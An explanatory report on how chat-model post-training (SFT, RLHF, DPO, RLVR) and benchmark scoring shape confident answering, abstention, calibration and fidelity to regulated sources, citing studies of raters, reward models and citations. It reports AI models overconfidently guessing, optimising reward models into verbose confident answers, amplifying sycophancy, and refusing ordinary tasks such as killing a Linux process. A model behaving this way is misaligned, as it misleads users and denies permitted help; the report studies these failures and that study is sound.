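# Confident answering, refusal and source fidelity in the post-training of chat models

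## What post-training rewards, and the behaviours at stake

A chat model is a large language model that answers questions as an assistant would. It starts as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Post-training is all later training meant to shape how the model answers. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with "George W. Bush", then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain, an online gambling law and other web text. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI produced by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops. Both outputs contain the right name, so most of what changed here is presentation, which means how an answer is put, including its tone,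 length, formatting, expressed certainty and number of citations.

People want post-training to change how a model behaves because a base model makes a poor assistant, but the change may have side effects. If training rewards polished, confident answers, a model may learn to give them even when it lacks the knowledge, or to leave out a condition because it makes a sentence awkward. These errors matter little in casual conversation but can matter a good deal in answers about legislation, medicine or financial rules.

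### The training stages

Most recipes start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but now on questions paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, people wrote most of the roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o. The model picks up the examples' tone along with their facts. Nobody scores the model's own attempts at this stage, and SFT by itself gives the model no signal that some other answer would have been worse.

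Preference optimisation supplies that signal. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely. In the original version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model first learns from these comparisons to predict which answer raters would prefer. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model gives each a single score, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the compared pairs. The raters may be people or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. Either way, their blind spots affect which answers are rewarded. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow pool of human labellers among the limits of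 early RLHF.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program or an answer key marks each answer right or wrong. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a later use of the Tülu 3 recipe, in which the RLVR prompts came from two sets of mathematics problems and from instructions that a rule can check were followed. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste against a learned judge, and RLVR as training against a program such as a unit test.

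In practice, developers reorder and repeat these steps. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, began with SFT on worked reasoning samples, followed by a long run of RLVR and a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples. Although the model was built chiefly for mathematics, its last stage used preference reward models as well as checkable problems.

Lambert argues in *Over Optimization* that a reward model's score is at best correlated with real usefulness, and that optimising for it too heavily yields "verbose, confident-sounding responses" that score well without helping more. Scoring answers with a program avoids this problem only where the program can recognise a right answer. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* that RLVR transfers poorly from mathematics to open-ended question answering because correctness there is hard to verify. Questions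 about regulations seem to fall between mathematics and open-ended questions, since the text is fixed but a single short string in an answer key will rarely capture both an obligation and its conditions.

### Why wording matters in regulated content

"Regulated content" can mean text whose wording has legal or regulatory force, such as a statute, a financial rulebook or a medicine's approved product information. It can also mean advice in fields where giving advice is regulated, such as medicine, law and finance.

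Small edits can change the meaning of the first kind of text. Under the European Commission's *English Style Guide* (2023), "shall" in the articles of EU legislation imposes an obligation, "may" gives permission, and "need not" gives permission not to do something. A paraphrase can replace "shall" with "must" and keep the same force, but "should" makes a duty look like advice. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), written for people who draft EU law, also distinguishes duties from advice. Non-binding acts must avoid imperative forms, and recommendations open with wording such as "It is recommended that Member States". The position of "only" matters too. "The council only proposed a bypass" implies that it did not build one, while "Only the council proposed a bypass" implies that others wanted something else.

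Conditions are even easier to lose. A provision that the Joint Practical Guide quotes as an example of overloaded drafting lets a member state depart from a rule on online services. The measure must be necessary for a listed reason such as public health or public security, target a service that harms or seriously threatens that interest, and be proportionate. The state must also first have asked the service's home country to act and have notified the Commission. The summary "Member states may derogate to protect public health" omits most of these conditions. The guide acknowledges that simplification often reduces precision, and the same conflict arises when a user asks a chat model for a simple explanation.

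Outdated sources cause a different kind of error. Amending acts use wording such as "Article 1 is replaced by the following", and from then on even an exact quotation of the old article misstates the law.

General word counts do not settle whether models soften obligations. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated and human text across stories, essays and question answering. The AI text used "should" and "have to" less often than the human text, but used "must" at least as often. This hardly suggests a general drift towards softer language, but it also does not show what happens to a given "shall" when a model summarises the article that contains it.

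### Terms that are easy to confuse

Source fidelity is whether an answer accurately reports what a given source contains, including its numbers, its conditions and how strongly it states its claims. Factual accuracy is whether the answer is true, whatever the source contains. An answer can be faithful but wrong if the source is outdated, or unfaithful but right if the source is misleading. Ma and colleagues had one annotator mark each sentence of an answer for fidelity and another, who could consult outside references, mark it for correctness.

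Ma and colleagues open with a debatable example. A model is asked when the novel *1984* was written, is given a document that says it was published in 1949, and answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949. He wrote it in 1948. Ma and colleagues treat this as too much reliance on a correct but misleading source. On a strict reading, the answer is also unfaithful to the source, since it replaces "published" with "written". The strict reading is the useful one for regulated text, where substitutions this small are the errors at issue. Matching an expected answer is not enough. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems for companies, points out that a response can contain the expected value and still add unsupported claims.

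Refusal is the umbrella term for two behaviours. Abstention is declining to answer because knowledge or evidence is lacking. Policy refusal is declining because the request seems harmful or out of bounds. Usage in the literature varies. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, call all of it abstention and separate three causes:

- an ambiguous question, such as when the film *Casino Royale* came out, without saying which version;
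- missing knowledge, such as who wrote a novel that does not exist;
- a conflict with human values, such as a request for a lock-picking tutorial.

Only the last of these is policy refusal in the sense used here. Itai and colleagues also measure errors in both directions, using the share of unanswerable or unsafe queries that a model declines and the share of answerable ones that it declines needlessly. Coverage, a related measure, is the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining. Accuracy figures mean little without it, since a model can look accurate by answering only easy questions.

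Policy refusals and abstentions for lack of knowledge look alike in the text, and they are partly alike inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts, on topics including "regulated guidance", and compared the internal activity of six models. The shifts in activity that accompanied the two kinds of refusal had similar directions, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. A classifier trained on policy refusals recognised abstentions with 81 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on abstentions recognised policy refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy. These results give some reason to expect that training one behaviour will disturb the other.

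Expressed confidence is part of how an answer is presented, through words such as "definitely" and "probably" or a stated percentage. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure of mismatch, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 70 are right, the gap in that group is 20 percentage points.

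When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it is generating text. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. Researchers therefore also estimate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, or from how consistently it repeats an answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for the match between this internal confidence and the model's wording, which is separate from fidelity to a source. The choice of measure can reverse a result, as Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. On multiple-choice questions, instruction tuning worsened calibration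 for internal measures but improved it for confidence put into words.

### An invented leaflet

The medicine, leaflet and answers in this example are invented. The leaflet for Dolvarin reads: "Adults must not take more than 8 tablets in 24 hours. Adults who weigh less than 50 kg must not take more than 4." A user supplies the leaflet and asks how many tablets an adult may take in a day. We assume that the leaflet is current and medically correct, and that raters like a friendly, certain tone (the evidence on this comes later).

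| Answer | Invented wording | Presentation | Source fidelity | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and faithful | "No more than 8 in 24 hours, or 4 if the adult weighs less than 50 kg." | Middling: clear but bare | High: both limits and the condition survive | Accurate |
| Polished | "Great question! Adults can safely take up to 8 tablets a day. Just space them out evenly." | High: warm and certain | Low: drops the weight condition and adds advice absent from the leaflet | Wrong for adults under 50 kg |
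| Abstention | "I don't have enough information to give a limit." | Low | Misreports the leaflet as insufficient | Gives no dose to mark; lowers coverage |
| Policy refusal | "I can't give advice about medicines." | Low | Reports nothing from the leaflet | Gives no dose to mark |

A grader whose answer key contains only "8 tablets" would pass the polished answer. A rater without the leaflet might pass it too, because they can't see that a condition is missing. To catch the error, the grader needs the source and a list of what the answer must keep from it.

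The abstention is a mistake here because the leaflet answers the question. Without the leaflet, abstention would be the best of the four answers if the model knew nothing about Dolvarin. Better documents would not change the policy refusal, because it does not depend on the evidence. If the manufacturer had lowered the limits since the leaflet was written, the plain answer would be faithful to the leaflet but dangerous.

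The example simplifies a real case. HSIB's *Unintentional paracetamol overdose in adult inpatients with low bodyweight*, a report by England's healthcare safety investigators, describes an 83-year-old woman who weighed about 40 kg and was prescribed 1 g of paracetamol four times a day in hospital. She developed liver toxicity and died, and the coroner found that the prescribed dose was too high and had contributed to her death. The product information for intravenous paracetamol sets doses by weight below 50 kg, but authorities disagree about tablets. HSIB reports that the British medicines regulator does not consider low weight alone a reason to reduce the dose, whereas the Irish health service's *Paracetamol dosing for adult patients under 50 kg* (HSE) lists it among the reasons that require an adjustment. In *Paracetamol dose and low body weight* (2022), the local health bodies NHS Vale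 of York and North Yorkshire CCGs ask prescribers to explain that the lower dose may not appear in the manufacturer's leaflet. An answer can therefore repeat a real leaflet exactly and still mislead a patient with low body weight. Graders can check an answer's fidelity against the leaflet, but they must decide which authority is right before they can check its accuracy.

### Two questions that need different evidence

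The cleanest way to test whether rewarding polished, confident answers makes models less accurate on regulated content would be to train copies of one model on the same material, change only what the reward favours, and compare their answers to the same regulatory questions. An audit of a released system can measure how often it errs, which matters to anyone relying on it, but the errors may come from the base model, an outdated document or the instructions a company adds at deployment. Comparing a model before and after chat training gives better evidence of the cause, though several stages usually change at once. The causes of refusals are also easy to misjudge. Some chat models of 2023 declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, an ordinary computing task, and critics complained of "too much RLHF". Lambert replies that the training method alone does not explain this, because developers'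 guidelines for the training data and their system prompts also shaped the behaviour.

One well-measured success would show that refusal, presentation and source fidelity can be tuned together, at least for the model and tasks tested. A failure would show much less, since a better recipe might exist. All three behaviours need to be measured on the same trained model, because a gain in fidelity may come from refusing more often, and a friendlier tone may hide the omission of a condition stated in the source. Whether the three can be tuned together is partly independent of whether common rewards harm accuracy. Common rewards could do harm that a different reward avoids, and a recipe that improves all three behaviours would not prove that the usual ones do damage.

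## Theory: when guessing pays and when a trade-off is unavoidable

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even before post-training, base models invent facts for statistical reasons, even if their training text contains no errors. They also argue that post-training fails to stop this because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version with new experiments appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

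### Why base models invent facts

The proof links writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them. It treats every plausible text as either valid or an error, and has four steps.

1. Set a quiz. Half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to tell them apart.
2. Let the base model take the quiz. A text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors.
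3. Look at the errors that pass. The model generates each of them with a probability above the cut-off, while each makes up only half the cut-off's worth of the quiz. The model therefore produces these falsehoods at least twice as often as it misjudges them.
4. Look at the valid texts that fail. A well-calibrated model gives texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training data do. The valid ones can absorb little of it, because they are few and each has a tiny share. Most of the rest must go to errors.

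Together the steps give a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × quiz failure rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ

δ is the difference between the model's total probability above the cut-off and the data's. Pretraining should keep δ small, because otherwise simply scaling the model's probabilities above the cut-off up or down would improve its predictions.

The limit matters most for facts with no pattern behind them. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a person's name gives no clue to which is right. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. With 100 million training examples, the sampling corrections in the theorem lower this minimum by about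 two percentage points. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Some facts in a rulebook, such as a fee or a transitional deadline that only one document states, are probably like birthdays. Well-known provisions that commentaries repeat are more like capitals. The birthday argument doesn't apply when the user supplies the document, because the fact is then in the prompt. The model can still make errors in that case, but they come from handling its input badly. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the correct answer is 1.

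Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that invented facts are inevitable. For any list of models that a computer could enumerate, they construct a set of "true" answers that differs from the first model's output on the first question, from the second model's on the second question, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong somewhere. They also use the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm solves in every case.

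These proofs require the model to answer every question. In the first, "I don't know" counts as wrong, and in the second, the only permitted outputs are yes and no. Kalai and colleagues reply that a database with a calculator attached could answer the questions it covers and abstain on all others, without inventing anything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point. It says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can abstain. This is compatible with the proofs, which show that no model can answer every question correctly but don't show that a chat model has to answer every question.

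### A scoring rule that makes abstention worthwhile

Benchmark scoring may help explain why chat models don't abstain more. On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining always scores 0, while a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model and a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

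Accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. The revised version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on most of the rest. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8 per cent correct against 20.2 for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining and did not show that it knew less.

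The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p)L from answering. To make answering pay only above some confidence t, set this expression to zero at p = t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) If a model is 60 per cent confident, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80 per cent the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. With no penalty, t is zero and any guess that might be right has a positive expected score.

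Penalties like this predate the proposal. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for rejecting uncertain inputs in 1970, and several national exams have deducted points for wrong answers. The new part of the proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question, so that the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

The rule treats all errors alike, which is a poor fit for regulated content, where a missing weight limit in a dosage answer can injure someone but a wrong article number is merely annoying. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their three categories also leave out partial answers, such as a correct general rule with a warning that exceptions may apply.

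### How a reward changes what a model says

The scoring argument is about tests with an answer key. Preference training needs a separate mathematical analysis, because a reward model can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

The usual objective in RLHF is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible solution has a simple form:

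new probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. A small β permits large changes. (Some papers use β for the inverse, so that 0.5 here is 2 there.)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one confident and one hedged. The reference model gives the confident answer 30 per cent of the time and the hedged one 70 per cent. The reward model scores the confident answer 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The confident answer's weight becomes 0.3 × exp(2), or about 2.22, while the hedged one's stays at 0.7. The new probability of the confident answer is 2.22 ÷ 2.92, or about 76 per cent. It would be 54 per cent with β at 1 and 96 per cent with β at 0.25.

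The calculation so far does not depend on whether the confident answer is true. If the reward model also deducts 2 points for a false answer and detects that this one is false, the advantage of 1 becomes a disadvantage of 1, and the confident answer falls to about 5 per cent. The same training method can therefore spread an error or nearly remove it, depending on whether the reward model detects it.

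*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the general version. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its theorem covers any measurable behaviour in an answer. Training to the optimum makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the weight exp(reward ÷ β) among the reference model's own answers. If the reference model almost never hedges, or almost always does, there is little variation for training to act on.

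They also trace the reward back to the raters. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance of one answer beating another is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. A 1-point advantage corresponds to winning 73 per cent of comparisons, so a moderate preference among raters for confident answers is enough to produce the jump from 30 to 76 per cent.

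Training can make confident answers rarer even when raters prefer them in most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the confident answer 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where it contains an obvious danger. The near-unanimous rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, so the average reward for confidence is slightly negative. Light training then makes confident answers a little rarer. Heavier training can reverse this, because the dangerous answer soon has almost no probability left to lose while the other nine continue to gain. Raters who notice serious errors can offset a preference for polished answers.

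DPO has the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, rearranged the formula so that the chat model's own probabilities imply the reward. For each pair of answers, training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁ ÷ q₁) − log(p₂ ÷ q₂)])

where p₁ and p₂ are the new model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, q₁ and q₂ are the reference model's, and σ is the same S-shaped curve. Z cancels because both answers share a prompt. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If raters choose the confident answer in 73 per cent of comparisons, the average loss in the example is lowest at 76 per cent, as before. If they choose it every time, the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 100 per cent. There is again no term for truth, which can enter only through the raters' choices.

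The formulas assume perfect optimisation, and the link back to raters also assumes unlimited comparison data. Real training has neither, so the formulas predict the direction of a change better than its size.

### Two kinds of trade-off

Some trade-offs follow from limited knowledge, and others from a reward that measures the wrong thing.

Coverage against errors is the first kind. Imagine 100 questions about financial rules. A model has a 95 per cent chance of being right on 40 of them, 70 per cent on another 30 and 20 per cent on the last 30. Suppose it also knows which questions are which. These are the results it can expect:

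| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 surest | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 |
| The 70 surest | 59 | 11 | 59 | 48 | 26 |
| All 100 | 65 | 35 | 65 | 30 | −40 |

Each extra block of answers adds errors, and no choice of reward can prevent this while the model's knowledge stays the same. The reward only determines where the model stops answering. Each penalty in the table has a different best stopping point, so a developer who never decides how heavily to penalize errors still ends up with one of the rows, usually the bottom one.

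A model has to trade correct answers against errors only if it already abstains on the right questions. A model that declines questions it could answer and guesses at ones it can't has room to give more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Better documents, or a search tool that finds them, can also ease the trade-off by letting the model answer more questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not change the incentive to guess, since a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search fails.

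The trade-off between polish and truth is of the second, avoidable kind. Mathematically, a warm tone or a clear layout doesn't have to reduce accuracy. For the invented Dolvarin leaflet, a model could be friendly and still keep the condition by writing "Happy to help! The limit is 8 tablets in 24 hours, or 4 if you weigh less than 50 kg". If training produces the version without the condition, the cause is a reward that favored friendliness and didn't penalize the omission.

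However, a reward for certainty or brevity can conflict with accuracy even when the raters know the subject, though a reward for politeness need not. Wording that expresses certainty about an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right is miscalibrated whatever the reward, and one short sentence cannot include every condition of a provision like the European rule on online services.

The theory proves that a model with fixed knowledge makes more errors when it answers more questions, and that training amplifies whatever correlates with reward. It does not establish whether common rewards favour confidence over truth on regulated content. That depends on which answers raters prefer and reward models score highly, which has to be measured.

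### Would different scoring change the models?

Kalai and colleagues argue that it would, because developers choose data, methods and finished models by their test scores. Their experiment supports part of this. They added a simple safeguard to four frontier models of late 2025: each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary accuracy. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also helped the other three models.

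Changed scoring can therefore change which method wins a comparison. The experiment did not retrain any model, so it does not show whether laboratories would respond by training differently. That seems plausible for laboratories competing on public leaderboards, but less so where customers reward a model for always having an answer. A new leaderboard would also leave the raters' preferences unchanged. Putting the penalty into the training reward is more direct, and it is easy where an answer key exists. This report covers such experiments later, alongside other attempts to train abstention.

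Stating the penalty in the prompt has often done little by itself. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a test of 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The prompt gave the penalty, allowed abstention and asked for the highest expected score. Abstention stayed near zero as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more at higher thresholds, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

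### Do models know when they are unsure?

A model can follow the rule only if it has some estimate of its chance of being right and acts on that estimate. There is better evidence that models have such estimates than that they act on them.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports more hopeful results for Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose error rate fell almost linearly as its confidence rose (a correlation of −0.97 across confidence bands). When the prompt set no threshold, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at 38.6 per cent confidence. If its confidence were well calibrated, that cutoff would suit an error penalty of about 0.6 points, which is far too lenient for a dosage question. Gemma also abstained more when the prompt set a higher threshold.

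*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' decisions to answer did not match their confidence estimates. Their stated confidence stayed stable as the penalty rose, so the estimates had not become less reliable. But the models kept answering hard questions even when the likely loss far exceeded the likely gain.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) is the closest test of the proposed rule, and its results are the most discouraging. It tested the wording from Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that always abstains. The models responded to the offer of abstention but hardly at all to the threshold. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold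 from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

Moon then told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, so they no longer had to judge this themselves. Their choices still barely changed with the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly. Two somewhat larger models did respond to a supplied probability, but this hardly carried over to decisions about their own answers. These models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and frontier models may do better, as the *Nature* experiment suggests. Still, the result shows that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is taking the stakes into account.

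Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. Coverage fell as intended, from 46 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 to 17 at 0.75 and 4 at 0.9, while accuracy on the released answers rose from 71 to 82 to 89 per cent. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure subjects, the system answered too often and, at a threshold of 0.75, again did worse than always abstaining. A firm that wanted such a filter for financial rules would probably need to fit the conversion on marked answers about those rules, since one fitted on general knowledge could give probabilities that are too high.

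## What human raters and reward models prefer

Preference training amplifies whatever correlates with the reward, so its effect on accuracy depends on which answers score well. Some researchers have measured which answers human raters prefer, and others have measured which answers score well with the reward models trained on those raters' comparisons.

### What crowdworkers penalise

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which flaws lower an answer's rating. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, including needless refusals, false statements and misreports of material in the prompt. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression estimating the effect of each kind of error on the rating, refusals lowered it most, while false statements and misreports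 had much smaller effects.

The tasks included summarising news articles and writing product descriptions from a specification, so the raters often had the source. Misreporting in these tasks is a failure of source fidelity. The low weight on misreporting suggests that having the source is not enough to make raters penalise unfaithful answers heavily.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed false statements and misreports in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more false statements than ordinary answers, but the careful check found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

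Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. The hidden instructions changed the tone directly, and the cautious answers got the lowest ratings, which suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because good answers sound assertive. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, so Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison. The models date from 2023, but raters' habits have probably changed less since then than the models' mistakes have.

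### Citations and users' votes

Citations let a reader check an answer, provided the cited page supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether users' votes depend on how well the cited pages support the claims. Visitors to a public website typed a question, saw answers from two anonymous chat systems with web search, and could vote for the better answer. In seven weeks the site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes.

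The analysis adds a term for features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that answer A wins = σ(s₁ − s₂ + γ × d)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the general strengths of the systems that wrote answers A and B, σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier, and d is the normalised difference between the answers on some feature, such as the number of citations. The regression estimates the coefficient γ. A positive γ means that answers with more of the feature win more often than the strength of their systems would predict.

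The coefficient γ for the number of citations was 0.209. Between two equally strong systems, the one that leads by one unit in citations has a 55 per cent chance of winning, instead of 50. A unit here is one step on the normalised scale, not one extra citation.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, which correspond to winning chances of 57.2 and 56.7 per cent, so users favoured both kinds almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some of the "irrelevant" citations accompanied claims that departed only slightly from the source, but in regulated text even a slight departure could turn a recommendation into a duty.

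Miroyan and colleagues stress that the results are correlations. Longer answers also won more often (coefficient 0.334), and they have room for more citations. A high citation count may also reflect a better search. One Perplexity system won 63.9 per cent of its comparisons with a large search context and 57.6 per cent with a medium one. The study does not show that adding an irrelevant link to an otherwise identical answer would win votes.

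### Researchers judge citations differently

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature. The initial voters, 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training, cast most or all of the 20,832 votes. The two competing models received the same 30 passages from papers, and the site removed headings, bold type and other formatting from their answers. A language model then labelled the citations in the answers from a sample of 3,000 votes.

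| Feature of the answer | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, combined with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Included in the figure above |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers' votes favoured supporting citations and went against irrelevant or contradicting ones. Zhao and colleagues combined those last two types, so the two studies do not quite measure the same thing. If the researchers were reacting to the contradictions, the negative coefficient would be weak evidence of how they react to irrelevant sources.

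*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. It separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources. Ten citations to the same paper have a diversity of 0, while ten citations to ten different papers have a diversity of log₂ 10, or about 3.3. The analysis also controlled for length and for how much content one answer had that the other lacked.

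With these controls, a one-standard-deviation lead in source diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same lead in citation count lowered it by 3.5 points, so among answers that drew on an equally wide range of sources, the researchers preferred those with fewer citations. The original SciArena analysis found a slightly positive effect of citation count. A likely reason for the reversal is that citing a new source raises both count and diversity, so when a model includes only count, its estimate for count also includes some of the effect of diversity.

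Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a set of research questions judged by people with PhD-level expertise. Diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points and count lowered it by 6.5. Mismatches between the numbered citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1 points. The sample is small and covers only two models, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The penalty for mismatches also doesn't necessarily show that the judges checked sources carefully, since a reader can notice that a citation is missing from the reference list without opening any of the papers.

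### Expertise, task or interface?

Expertise is the most natural explanation for the difference, though the studies also differed in several other ways. Researchers know the literature and may notice when a paper does not support a claim, while a member of the public may take links as a sign of thorough work.

Search Arena's task differed from SciArena's. Most Search Arena users wanted something other than a simple fact, such as a recommendation or an analysis, and the competing systems did their own searches. A user might reasonably treat many citations as evidence that a system had searched widely. In SciArena, both models had the same passages, so the number of citations was weaker evidence of the quality of the search.

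The interface seems a weaker explanation, although plain text may have helped the researchers concentrate on content. Voters on both sites could open the sources. Search Arena also randomly varied citation style and found no significant effect on votes. Separating the effect of expertise from that of other factors would require showing the same answers to researchers and the public in the same interface, which nobody has done.

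For regulated content, the public's votes may be more relevant than specialists' votes. Someone who asks a chat model about a tax deadline or a medicine usually knows less about the subject than a researcher asking about their own field, and is less likely to notice that a cited page is irrelevant. If developers train on such users' votes, the reward may favour answers that look well sourced, even where specialists would object.

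Judge models are a cheaper substitute for specialists, but their preferences differ. Hou and colleagues gave the specialists' comparisons to four judge models, which could not open the cited papers. On the SciArena comparisons, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the specialists did. They differed on citation count. Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one trained as a reward model, penalised a one-standard-deviation lead in citation count by 12.8 points, while two others showed no significant effect. On the ResearchQA comparisons, none of the four shared the specialists' strong dislike of mismatched citations.

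Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference lists of some answers without changing the text. Wrong years and scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Attaching the wrong web addresses to real titles lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, though a reader who followed those links would land on the wrong paper. Judges also reacted more to incorrect past years than to future years, which are obviously impossible. The judges respond to how references look, but not reliably to whether a reader could use them. The choice of judge can also matter in training. In an experiment on EU financial rules, covered later, judge models rewarded citation density.

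### Reward models and stated confidence

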